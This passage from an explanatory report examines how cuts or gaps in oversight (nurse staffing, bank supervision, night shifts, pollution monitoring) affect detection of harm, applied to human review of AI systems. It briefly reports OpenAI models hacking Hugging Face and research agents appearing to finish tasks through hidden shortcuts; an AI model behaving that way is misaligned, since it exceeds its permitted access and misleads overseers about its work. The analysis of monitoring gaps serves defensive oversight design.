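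In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set a minimum number of nurses per patient in selected hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that had no minimum, before the change and two years later. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with a minimum and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could be due to chance. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death.

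This design compares each group's change over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups. But the state chose which hospitals had to comply, so those hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. The researchers also measured staffing by surveying nurses, and had reliable staffing figures for only 36 of the 55 hospitals. Even so, the Queensland study is the best evidence here that a deliberate, lasting change in staff numbers affects outcomes, and the effect it found is in the same direction as in the studies of single wards.

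### When supervisors left a region's savings banks

Banks can deliberately change their behaviour when nobody is watching. In the early 1980s, US savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly for homes. A regional office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised those in five states. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned. Most of the other 11 were clerks or junior assistants, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

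Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The official reason for moving was better transport links, not the condition of the region's thrifts. Federally chartered thrifts there kept the same rules as those elsewhere, so only supervision changed. The figures below come from the 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. The published version reaches the same main conclusions.

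The people who left were supervisors, who judged whether a thrift's loans and managers were sound and pressed it to correct problems. Separate examiners checked the books for technical compliance. Far fewer examiners left, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many shrank from several days to part of a day. A count of examinations would therefore have understated the loss of oversight.

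Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much the region's thrifts changed after the move and subtracted the change among thrifts elsewhere, a method called difference in differences. On average, the region's thrifts increased their risky property investments by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets more than thrifts elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. In their own reports, their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, looked slightly better than that of thrifts elsewhere because of accounting devices. Without those devices, it was about one percentage point of assets lower.

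In early 1986, other regions lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 number, enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals. The extra risk-taking stopped growing once the visiting staff arrived. Someone who looked only at enforcement actions would have concluded that misconduct suddenly became more common in 1986. This is surveillance bias, the error of mistaking an increase in recorded harm caused by closer inspection for an increase in harm itself.

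Many of the risky investments later went bad. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision raised the odds of failure by 30%, which caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because they made it indirectly, applying the relationship between risky assets and failure in other regions to the extra risk in this one. They have more direct evidence that the authorities were slow to act. A failed thrift in this region was about three times as likely as one elsewhere to have been short of the required capital a year before the authorities dealt with it.

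Two comparisons count against falling oil prices as the explanation, although much of the region depended on oil. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not increase their risky lending in the same way. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. The main remaining weakness is that only one region lost its supervisors, so something else peculiar to its thrifts could have contributed. Congress had also recently allowed thrifts to make many of these investments, so the same resignations a decade earlier might have done less damage.

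These results undermine the earlier assumption that an AI system would cause 1,000 harmful events regardless of review coverage. Suppose that halving coverage also led people who misuse the system to do so more often, raising harmful events by 20% to 1,200. Reviewers would detect 202 and miss 998, compared with 664 missed before the cut and 832 missed after it if behaviour had not changed.

### Wikipedia without its anti-vandalism bot

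When oversight is cut, people can take longer to find harm but still find it eventually. ClueBot NG is a program that finds vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia and reverts it, restoring the earlier text. It made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day on average between 2010 and early 2013, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's engineers track their work. The bot stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks each time.

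Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that the time to revert an edit almost doubled during these outages. Other editors and tools initially reverted a significantly smaller proportion of the edits made while the bot was down, but they eventually reverted the ones they had missed. The bot's absence therefore delayed detection but apparently caused little permanent loss of it.

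The delay still matters to readers. If 60 people an hour read an article, about 10 will see vandalism that stays up for the usual 10 minutes, and about 20 will see it if it stays up for 20. The log eventually records one reverted edit in both cases, and a count of undetected edits would not include the extra readers, no matter when it was taken.

Geiger and Halfaker could count only damage that somebody eventually reverted. A plausible false date that no editor has questioned looks like any other text, so their data can't rule out that some damage was never repaired. These outages also involved the loss of the software that does the first pass, not a planned change in the number of human editors, and people took over the software's work slowly.

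### Changes in AI oversight staff

In 2026, OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times). Senior staff in separate teams took over particular areas, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called the cuts part of a streamlining process before its stock-market listing. The cuts came after several of its models hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI tools. The company's head of safety and its ethics lead also left.

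An assessment team does most of its work before release, testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A monitoring team reads flags and investigates incidents once people are using the model. Cutting the monitoring team immediately reduces coverage and delays the review of flags, but after cuts to the assessment team, the queue of flags may look normal for months. The harm comes when the company releases a model with a dangerous ability that nobody tested for and no filter is designed to detect. Even a large monitoring team would then get no flags about that ability.

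OpenAI's reorganisation therefore does not, by itself, mean that fewer people are reading flagged conversations. It may not have reduced assessment much either, if the new owners of each area have enough time for it. Engadget gives no staff numbers from before and after the reorganisation, and no figures on what the old team detected or what its successors detect. Outsiders would also have difficulty measuring a cut at the EU's AI Office, because the law sets no staffing figure to compare against.

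A company could measure such a change itself by planting errors, as in the Australian proposal for limiting review loads. It would plant equally difficult cases before and after the reorganisation and compare how many its staff recognised and how quickly. It could also match its rosters with the times of its flags and reviews, as the hospital researchers did with rosters and patient records.

### How far the findings apply to AI

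The numerical results of the nurse studies are the part that applies least well to AI oversight. A ward nurse has only a handful of patients and sees them all, so a staff shortage mostly delays checks. An AI reviewer may be responsible for millions of sessions and will never see most of them. But a single software fault can affect thousands of sessions. A reviewer who recognises the fault once can have it corrected for everyone, so it matters how soon someone sees the first example.

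Suppose ten reviewers each read 80 sessions a day, chosen at random from a chatbot's 10 million daily sessions. They cover 0.008% of them. If they recognise 80% of the harmful sessions they read, and one example is enough to identify the fault, the mean time to find it depends on how many sessions it affects:

| Sessions affected per day | Ten reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 days | 3.1 days |
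| 500 | 31 days | 63 days |
| 10 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |

Halving the team from ten reviewers to five delays detection of the common fault by a day or two. It makes almost no practical difference for the rare fault, because even ten reviewers would probably never have found it, and only a better filter or a complaint would help. The cut does the most lasting damage with faults of intermediate frequency, because the system or the evidence may be gone before reviewers find them. If the company replaces the model after six weeks, ten reviewers have a 74% chance of finding the fault that affects 500 sessions a day before then, and five reviewers have a 49% chance.

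This also limits what we can predict from the Wikipedia outages. They match AI oversight most closely in that software does the first pass in both, so a broken filter could reasonably be expected to lengthen detection delay sharply in AI oversight too. The later recovery is less likely to happen there, because a vandalised article stays in public view until one of its many readers fixes it, while a private chatbot conversation usually has one reader, who may believe the answer.

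The thrift study applies to people who can choose how to behave. Someone who uses a model to write scams may notice that the company no longer closes accounts, and a company that deploys AI may take more risks if its regulator stops visiting. Accidental errors don't respond this way. The clinic's chatbot gives the same wrong advice about chest pain whether or not a nurse will read it. So losing reviewers is likely to hide deliberate misuse and, if the misusers can tell that the reviewers have gone, to increase it as well.

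## What reviewers miss in the cases they examine

Most of the examples so far assume that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful cases they read, however many they read. Real reviewers are less consistent. For decades, psychologists have studied errors like that of the on-call engineer who closed the alert, mostly in people who search radar displays, luggage X-rays and medical scans. Their work gives several reasons to expect overloaded reviewers to recognise a smaller share of the harmful cases they read.

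### Skill and threshold

Calling a harmful case harmful is a hit, passing it is a miss, and calling a harmless case harmful is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such decisions, assumes that every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm, and that the reviewer calls the case harmful when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful cases give more evidence on average, but some harmless cases look more alarming than some harmful ones.

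The theory separates the threshold from the reviewer's skill at telling the two kinds apart. Its measure of skill is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average harmful case and the average harmless one, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but the clinic nurses' sensitivity of 80% was a hit rate, which depends on their threshold as well as their skill.

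Suppose a team reads 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful, and its d′ is 2.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 42 | 8 | 151 | 84% |
| Middling | 35 | 15 | 63 | 69% |
| Strict | 25 | 25 | 22 | 50% |

The team's skill is the same in every row, but it misses three times as many harms with the strict threshold as with the lenient one, and raises far fewer false alarms.

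A heavy load gives reviewers a reason to be strict. If reading a case takes six minutes, and writing up each case they call harmful takes another 20, the 1,000 cases take about 164 hours with the lenient threshold and 116 with the strict one. A team with 120 hours can finish only if it uses the strict threshold. Reviewers with a full queue may become less willing to call a doubtful case harmful without anyone deciding that they should, and their manager will see an empty queue and fewer escalations. A reviewer can also save time by skimming, which lowers d′ itself, because someone who reads half of a transcript has less evidence to judge.

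### Rare harms

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they were also much quicker to answer that there was no tool.

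Some of these misses are slips of the hand, since people who have answered "no" many times may press "no" again before they think. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, review experiments in which letting people correct their last answer eliminated the prevalence effect in some easy searches but not in difficult ones. Training doesn't remove the effect either, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it among professionals in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

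The most realistic test took place in a working breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible enough to detect, since in the laboratory all six readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

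A stricter threshold probably explains only part of the difference. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which implies that d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If d′ had stayed at 1.8, the stricter threshold would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. d′ is an imperfect measure because it assumes that harmful cases vary no more than harmless ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites recent evidence for an alternative that lets harmful cases vary more. With that alternative, the stricter threshold alone would have raised misses to only about 15%.

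The rest of the misses may come from people stopping their search too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research where people looked at fewer of the objects in each image when targets were rare. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in ways other than the number of cancers, and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't be the cause, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patient is real. Interruptions in the clinic could still have contributed.

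People are also more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game whose players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff attributes this to players adjusting their search to how often they see each item. Similarly, a reviewer who sees abusive messages every day might recognise them reliably but approve a rarer kind of harmful reply, such as one that calmly and wrongly attributes chest pain to a strained muscle.

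Harmful AI outputs are usually rare. With the fault that affected 500 of a chatbot's 10 million daily sessions, each reviewer would see a harmful session only about once in 250 working days. Filters make harm more common in the queue. In the clinic's example, 4% of all sessions were harmful, compared with 12% of the flagged sessions the nurses read, so the filter may also have made the nurses better at recognising harm. A team needs random samples to find what its filter misses, but harm is rarer in them, so reviewers are likely to be least alert when reading them. If the AI system improves, reviewers may similarly miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

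All of these experiments used pictures. Judging whether advice is dangerous is a different task from finding a knife in a bag, and it may even produce the opposite error. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the rare-target effect with another response to rarity, in which people who seldom see a target begin to count milder cases as targets. Reviewers who did this would raise more false alarms and miss fewer harmful cases. Either shift is possible in AI review, so a team can't assume that its threshold will stay the same over several months.

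### Attention over a long shift

Attention declines during a long watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) summarises the classic demonstration, Mackworth's 1948 study of Royal Air Force radar operators. The operators watched a hand move round a clock-like dial and reported its occasional jumps. They began to miss more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes and performed worst from about half an hour. A short break restored their performance. Having to listen for something else as well, such as a telephone call, worsened it, which is direct evidence that an extra duty can reduce detection.

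Later research shows that the decline depends heavily on the task. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues found that it varied with how fast events arrived and whether people had to remember what they were looking for. Signals in those studies lasted at most a second and a half, so anyone who glanced away could miss one. By contrast, an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener has decided. Speed and colleagues report mixed results for similar inspection work. Inspectors who searched for weeds from the air got worse over several hours, while people who tested for defects at their own pace showed no decline in four hours.

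AI oversight includes both kinds of work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers sometimes watch an agent while it runs and sometimes check its work afterwards. Someone watching an agent's actions as they happen is in much the same position as Mackworth's operators. A nurse reading yesterday's transcripts is more like the X-ray screener, because a lapse of attention slows her down but need not make her miss anything.

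Tiredness can also raise or lower the threshold at which reviewers flag a case. Ghylin and colleagues tested professional baggage screeners in a laboratory over four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, the screeners found fewer threats but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests a stricter threshold rather than a loss of skill. Radiologists sometimes shift in the other direction. *Role of Radiologist Experience and Fatigue Level in Recommending Additional Imaging*, in The ASCO Post, reports that less experienced radiologists were more likely to ask for further scans later in the day. An AI company that plots confirmed harms by hour could therefore see a rise or fall caused entirely by changes in its reviewers.

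### Checking a system that is usually right

Reviewers of AI systems often see an automated assessment with each case, such as a low risk score or an agent's report that all tests passed. In signal detection terms, automation bias means that a reassuring assessment raises the reviewer's threshold too far, so she demands stronger evidence before she calls the case harmful. Trusting an assessment that is usually right saves time and usually does little damage. It does damage when the assessment is wrong, as it did among the 27 radiologists with AI suggestions, and those are the cases for which the company needs a human reviewer.

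An agent's finished result can also mislead reviewers, as it could have in the tests of the AI Scientist. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where experts test agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, and only a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh describe individual failures but don't report what share of failures reviewers miss. Checking the steps as well as the result takes longer, so a team that reviews agents properly gets through fewer cases.

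Some changes to the AI system might help without using reviewers' time. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI answers that expressed uncertainty in words. They also cite a warning that people can misread an AI system's explanations, so adding more text to each case could backfire.

Langer and colleagues propose measuring how often people override wrong outputs, but a reviewer who overrides everything would score perfectly on that measure alone. A company that also records how often reviewers override correct outputs can calculate d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. It can then tell whether a fall in detection comes from lower skill or a stricter threshold for overriding. Training may improve skill, but it won't help much if reviewers have become stricter because they lack the time to write up cases.

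### Remedies and the time they take

Breaks are the simplest remedy. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of reviewing images at a time, followed by a break of at least ten minutes, according to CASRA (2018), a research centre for security screening. The same schedule would take up a third of each reviewer's time, leaving the team of three that receives 24 flags an hour with the equivalent of two reviewers. They could finish only 20 reviews an hour, so the backlog would grow by four an hour.

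The evidence for such frequent breaks is weak when the image stays on the screen. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, one group of screeners worked through a simulated hour of baggage screening without stopping, and another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group got worse over the hour. The breaks reduced distress, which is a good reason to have them, but they did not improve detection. An hour is also much shorter than a shift, so we can infer little from the result about someone who reads transcripts all day.

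Rotation can waste less staff time than breaks if there is other useful work to do. Speed and colleagues report that US airport officers, who were trained for all six checkpoint duties, spent 30 minutes at the X-ray machine and then about an hour away from it. The origin of the 30-minute limit is unclear, and no one had established that it was the best length. CASRA notes that rotation is harder when screeners work away from the checkpoint. AI reviewers face the same difficulty unless they can alternate reading with work such as writing up cases or calling customers.

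A second reviewer doubles the reading time for each case and may catch few of the harms the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful cases, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. But Chen and Howe cite experiments by Wolfe's group in 2007 in which people tended to miss the same targets. Two people together found no more targets than the better of them did alone.

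Even independent second readings can reduce the number of harms caught by a team that is short of time. Suppose the team has 1,000 flagged cases, 50 of them harmful, and can do 1,000 readings. Reading every case once at 70% sensitivity catches 35 harms. Reading a random half of them twice catches about 23, because the other half goes unread. Second readings make more sense for the most severe cases, or once the team has read every case.

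Forcing people to slow down did not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones. The group showed people 1,000 luggage images, few of which contained weapons, and interspersed ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a weapon. The bursts reduced misses to the level for common targets, but false alarms increased. The bursts also made up about 29% of all the images people viewed. In later experiments with airport screeners and with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, bursts also improved d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so a team would have to keep repeating the bursts.

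Chen and Howe tested a more continuous version, mixing known targets into the whole queue. They replaced the second reader with these extra images, so the total workload stayed the same, and told participants what they were doing. Adding about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants, mostly students without medical training, found more of the real targets. In the experiment with more realistic images, however, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that this increase in false alarms would be unacceptable in cancer screening and advised against a clinical trial.

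An AI review team might weigh the tradeoff differently. Planted cases can also be used to measure sensitivity, but they seem mainly to make reviewers flag cases more readily. If the team with 50 harmful cases in 1,000 moved from the strict threshold to the lenient one, it would catch 17 more harms and spend about 49 more hours on write-ups, or nearly three hours per additional harm. Planting cases at Chen and Howe's rate would add about 71 hours of reading, for a total of roughly seven hours per additional harm. A clinic looking for missed heart attacks might consider that worthwhile, but a shop looking for two-euro overcharges probably would not.

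## Reduced review at nights, weekends and holidays

The man with chest pain used the clinic's chatbot on a Saturday night, and nobody was due to read a transcript until Monday. Oversight can weaken outside working hours for three reasons. Fewer people are on duty, and they may be tired. Someone who notices a problem may be unable to reach anyone authorized to correct it. And people who want to avoid notice may wait until they expect nobody to be looking.

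These causes need different remedies. Extra reviewers make up for thin staffing, but they don't help if no one on duty has the authority to act. People who deliberately time their activity to avoid review can also move it to any hours the company still leaves uncovered.

### How long a fault waits for the next shift

Suppose a company's reviewers work from nine to five, Monday to Friday. They are on duty for 40 of the week's 168 hours. The other 128 consist of four 16-hour nights and one 64-hour weekend. If faults are equally likely to start at any time, the average fault waits 15.2 hours before a reviewer is on duty. The weekend accounts for four-fifths of that average, because more faults start during a longer gap and they wait longer on average.

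The average wait therefore depends heavily on when a company schedules extra review hours. Adding an eight-hour shift on Saturday and another on Sunday would cut it to 5.3 hours. Using the same 16 hours to keep reviewers later on weekdays would cut it only to about 13. A public holiday on Monday lengthens the weekend gap to 88 hours, and a fault that starts during that gap waits 44 hours for review on average instead of 32.

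Flags also pile up while the office is closed. Suppose three reviewers work nine to five on weekdays and each finish ten reviews an hour, while the system produces four flags an hour around the clock. The reviewers can finish 1,200 reviews a week and receive only 672 flags, so their utilisation is 56%. But 256 flags are waiting when they start work on Monday. If they review flags in order, they won't reach one that arrives at nine that morning until about half past nine on Tuesday. A manager who looks only at the weekly average would not expect this delay.

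### Cardiac arrests at night

Hospitals never close, so researchers can compare how well they work at different hours. Cardiac arrest is useful to study because survival depends heavily on how soon someone notices and starts treatment. In a study of US hospitals, Peberdy and colleagues (2008) found that 14.7% of patients whose hearts stopped at night survived to leave hospital, compared with 19.8% of those whose hearts stopped during the day or evening.

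Survival after cardiac arrest in hospital was lower at night and on weekends than during the day and evening on weekdays, even after the researchers adjusted for many differences between the patients, the arrests and the hospitals (VCU News, 2008). Night ran from 11 p.m. to 6:59 a.m., and the weekend from 11 p.m. on Friday to 6:59 a.m. on Monday.

The adjustment may have removed too little or too much. It can't account for unrecorded differences, so patients whose hearts stop at night may still have been sicker than those whose hearts stop by day. The same problem complicates the long dispute over patients admitted at weekends. But some features of an arrest may result from late discovery. If a nurse finds a patient ten minutes later than she would have by day, his heart may be in a worse state when she arrives. His condition is then a mediator, a step through which reduced oversight causes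 harm, and adjusting for it would hide part of that harm.

The study is good evidence that something about nights is worse for patients. But part of the difference could be due to slow responses, not just late detection, as with the deaths on understaffed wards.

### Missed checks and slow escalation

Research on vital signs examines detection more directly. Staff on general wards measure them less often at night, for reasons that *Relationships between healthcare staff characteristics and the conduct of vital signs observations* describes as unclear. Each nurse usually has more patients at night, and the skill mix changes. Redfern and colleagues also suspected that staff are reluctant to wake patients, which can be sensible because broken sleep can harm patients' health.

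Forgetfulness is probably not the main reason for the difference between day and night. One hospital gave nurses handheld devices that scheduled each patient's next check based on the early warning score. A clock on the screen turned amber when the check was due and red when it was overdue by 30% of the interval. *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* reports that the difference persisted. A reminder doesn't help if a nurse is too busy to do the check or thinks the patient should sleep.

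The timetable may be part of the problem. Nurses do many of their checks in rounds, and on some wards the rounds are unevenly spaced, leaving long gaps. *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* suggests that wards with many sick patients could reduce late and missed checks by spreading the work over four busy periods a day instead of three. If evenly spaced, the rounds would then be six hours apart instead of eight. An AI review team that reads transcripts in one long session each morning could similarly spread its reading over the day without hiring anyone.

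Noticing a problem helps little if nobody responds. *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* examined patients who moved from intensive care to an ordinary ward. Of 28 patients who moved overnight, 12 had a first warning score on the ward high enough to require escalation under the hospital's protocol. Staff escalated only two of these cases, and 3 to 9 hours passed before they recorded another score. Of 12 patients who moved during the day, two had scores that high, and staff escalated both.

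These numbers are very small. If the hour made no difference to escalation, there would still be about a 7% chance that both daytime patients were among the four whose cases staff escalated. But the study separates failing to measure a patient's condition from failing to act on the measurement, which death rates combine. Staff had recorded an alarming score for these patients, so the failure came afterwards. The nurse may not have understood the score, or she may have understood it and had nobody to call. Staff interviewed for the study said that fewer people were on duty at night, with a weaker skill mix and less specialist support.

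### A trial of specialists at night

If nights are dangerous because senior staff are at home, hospitals could put senior staff on duty at night. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) tested this for a year in a 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*. Each week, they randomly chose whether an intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, would be in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., so sicker patients were no more likely to arrive in one kind of week than in the other.

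The night intensivists made no detectable difference to deaths in the unit, and patients stayed there for about the same time. Among 1,598 patients, 19% of those who arrived when a night intensivist was scheduled died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others (relative risk 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.28). Kerlin and colleagues also found no significant benefit among patients who arrived at night, the most severely ill, or those who came when the junior doctors were least experienced, the three groups in which they had expected the largest benefits.

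This result is compatible with lower survival after night-time cardiac arrests, because the trial changed only whether an intensivist was in the unit at night. The cardiac arrest study compared night with day, and a hospital's number of nurses, the experience of its doctors, the services it can offer and its patients may all differ between the two. In weeks without a night intensivist, the unit in the trial still had three junior doctors in the building and usually one nurse for every two patients. The junior doctors had to discuss each new admission and critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour, in person or by telephone. On a typical night, the intensivists at home took two calls.

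The patients in the comparison group therefore already had close observation and quick access to someone with authority. The trial tested whether more expertise at the bedside also helps. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study of 49 US intensive care units that fits this explanation. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower mortality in the 22 units where intensivists did not routinely treat patients by day, but not in the 27 units where they were always involved by day.

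The trial also can't rule out a modest benefit. The lower end of its confidence interval corresponds to a fall in deaths from 18% to about 16%, which would matter to patients. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that night intensivists may save too few people for a trial of this size to detect, or that an extra change of doctor may harm some patients and cancel the benefit to others. They also warn against applying the result to units with fewer or less well-trained junior doctors.

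The trial suggests that adding an expert at three in the morning may achieve little for an AI company that already has trained reviewers on duty and an engineer who answers the phone within minutes. It doesn't show that the same is true of the clinic, where nobody reads transcripts from Friday to Monday.

### Oil and air pollution when nobody is checking

A person who knows the reviewers' roster can take advantage of it. Someone who begins at five on Friday, just as the reviewers leave, has 64 hours before anyone returns. The average wait for a reviewer is less than a quarter as long when a software fault starts at a random time.

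Ship crews on the North Sea appear to have taken advantage of weaker enforcement at night to discharge oil illegally. Dutch coast guard aircraft can detect oil with radar at any hour, but at night an observer on board can't visually confirm that it is oil, so a defendant can contest the evidence in court. *Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (2017), by Ben Vollaard of Tilburg University, used data from surveillance flights between 1992 and 2011 and found a sudden increase in illegal discharges after sunset. The time of sunset changes over the year, so Vollaard could distinguish evasion from daily routine. If the increase came from a routine such as cleaning tanks after dinner, it would occur at the same hour in June and December.

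The aircraft still flew at night, but darkness reduced the chance that a sighting would lead to a conviction, so the problem was not mainly a shortage of watchers. Tilburg University's interview *Ben Vollaard* adds that dumping is harder to detect at night, in which case the flight records would understate the increase. An AI company could create a similar incentive if its reviewers saw misuse at weekends but nobody could close an account until Monday.

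The size of the shift to night-time discharges is less clear. An earlier draft of the study, *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2015), found the shift only after 1999, when the authorities tightened the rules further. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention this restriction. Total discharges had already fallen considerably by 1999, so the shift was small in absolute terms. If the draft is right, enforcement prevented much of the pollution, and some of the remaining offenders switched to discharging at night.

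Air pollution provides a larger test. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure fine particles only once every six days, and it published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 using satellite measurements, which were taken on both. Almost no other human activity follows a six-day cycle, and the monitored day moves through the week, so weekly patterns of traffic and work can't explain a difference.

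The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day.

Zou examined what happened when agencies retired a monitor and found that the gap came from lower pollution on monitored days. Pollution on the other days was normal, so it had not simply moved from one day to another. Local governments seem to have helped reduce pollution on monitored days, when they were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings. They had a reason to do this, because a county that exceeds the limit faces costly restrictions.

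When people behave better because someone is watching, the watched hours make the whole week look better than it is, but the unwatched hours are no worse than they would otherwise be. This differs from the oil discharges, where moving harm into unwatched hours makes those hours worse. A company that reads only weekday sessions could overestimate how well its users behave across the week. The same mistake could happen with AI agents if the developers who run them take more care on days when they expect an audit.

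The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the comparison with data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on days without monitoring at sites that measured every third day, and about 4% higher at daily sites when their monitors were off. The result for the six-day schedule, which Zou had studied, was inconclusive. In site-by-site comparisons, 36% of the intermittent sites had significantly worse air on average when their monitors were off, compared with 4% of the daily sites.

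The inspectors found no proof of malicious behaviour at any site, and innocent causes are possible. For example, daily monitors might break down more often in heat or smoke, when the air is also worse. But of the sites where the air was worse when the monitor was off, 18% met the legal standard and would have failed it if the inspectors' estimates for the missing days had counted.

The EPA Office of Inspector General also concluded that the agency lacked the capacity to find underreported pollution in so much data. It recommended that the EPA restrict access to the monitoring schedule and regularly compare the monitors' results with independent measurements, and the EPA agreed to both. Keeping a schedule secret costs almost nothing, but people can sometimes work it out from experience. Continuous monitoring is more reliable but costs more. Zou cites a 1993 EPA estimate that a site cost about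 $21,000 a year if it measured every sixth day and $41,000 if it measured daily.

Unlike air inspectors, who can't go back and measure last Saturday's air at ground level, AI companies can review last Saturday's conversations if they have kept them. Reading a random sample from every hour of the week would show whether harmful use is more common at night, even if all the reviewers work during the day. However, any harm in those conversations could continue until a reviewer read them.

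### Ransomware outside business hours

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. Attackers have a reason to launch it when few staff are working, because staff who notice it early may be able to stop it. Sophos' *Stopping real-world attacks* (2026), based on 661 incidents that the company handled, reports that in 88% of the ransomware cases, attackers launched the ransomware outside business hours. Sophos sells round-the-clock monitoring, so it benefits if readers find this figure alarming.

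The number is less striking because most of the week lies outside business hours. Sophos doesn't define business hours there, but 76% of the week falls outside a five-day, nine-to-five schedule, and 70% falls outside a five-day, eight-to-six schedule. Attackers who chose their times at random would therefore launch 70% to 76% of their ransomware outside business hours.

Dividing each share by the number of hours it covers gives a fairer comparison. With a 40-hour business week, the 88% of launches outside business hours are spread over 128 hours, or about 0.69% per hour. The 12% within business hours are spread over 40 hours, or 0.30% per hour. On average, an hour outside business time therefore has about 2.3 times as many launches as an hour inside it.

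| Event | Share outside business hours | Hourly rate outside vs inside, 40-hour week | Hourly rate outside vs inside, 50-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 79% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Ransomware launch | 88% | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |

Attackers steal data outside business hours only slightly more often than chance would predict, but they launch ransomware at those times clearly more often. This makes sense if attackers choose their time, because copying files can go unnoticed in a busy office, while encrypting them stops people from working.

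The 88% figure has other possible explanations. An attacker who works ordinary office hours eight time zones away would strike outside the victim's business hours without planning to. Staff may also stop more attacks during the day before the ransomware launches, so fewer daytime attacks would enter the figures. In that case, part of the 88% would reflect successful daytime detection, which is still an argument for having people on duty at night.

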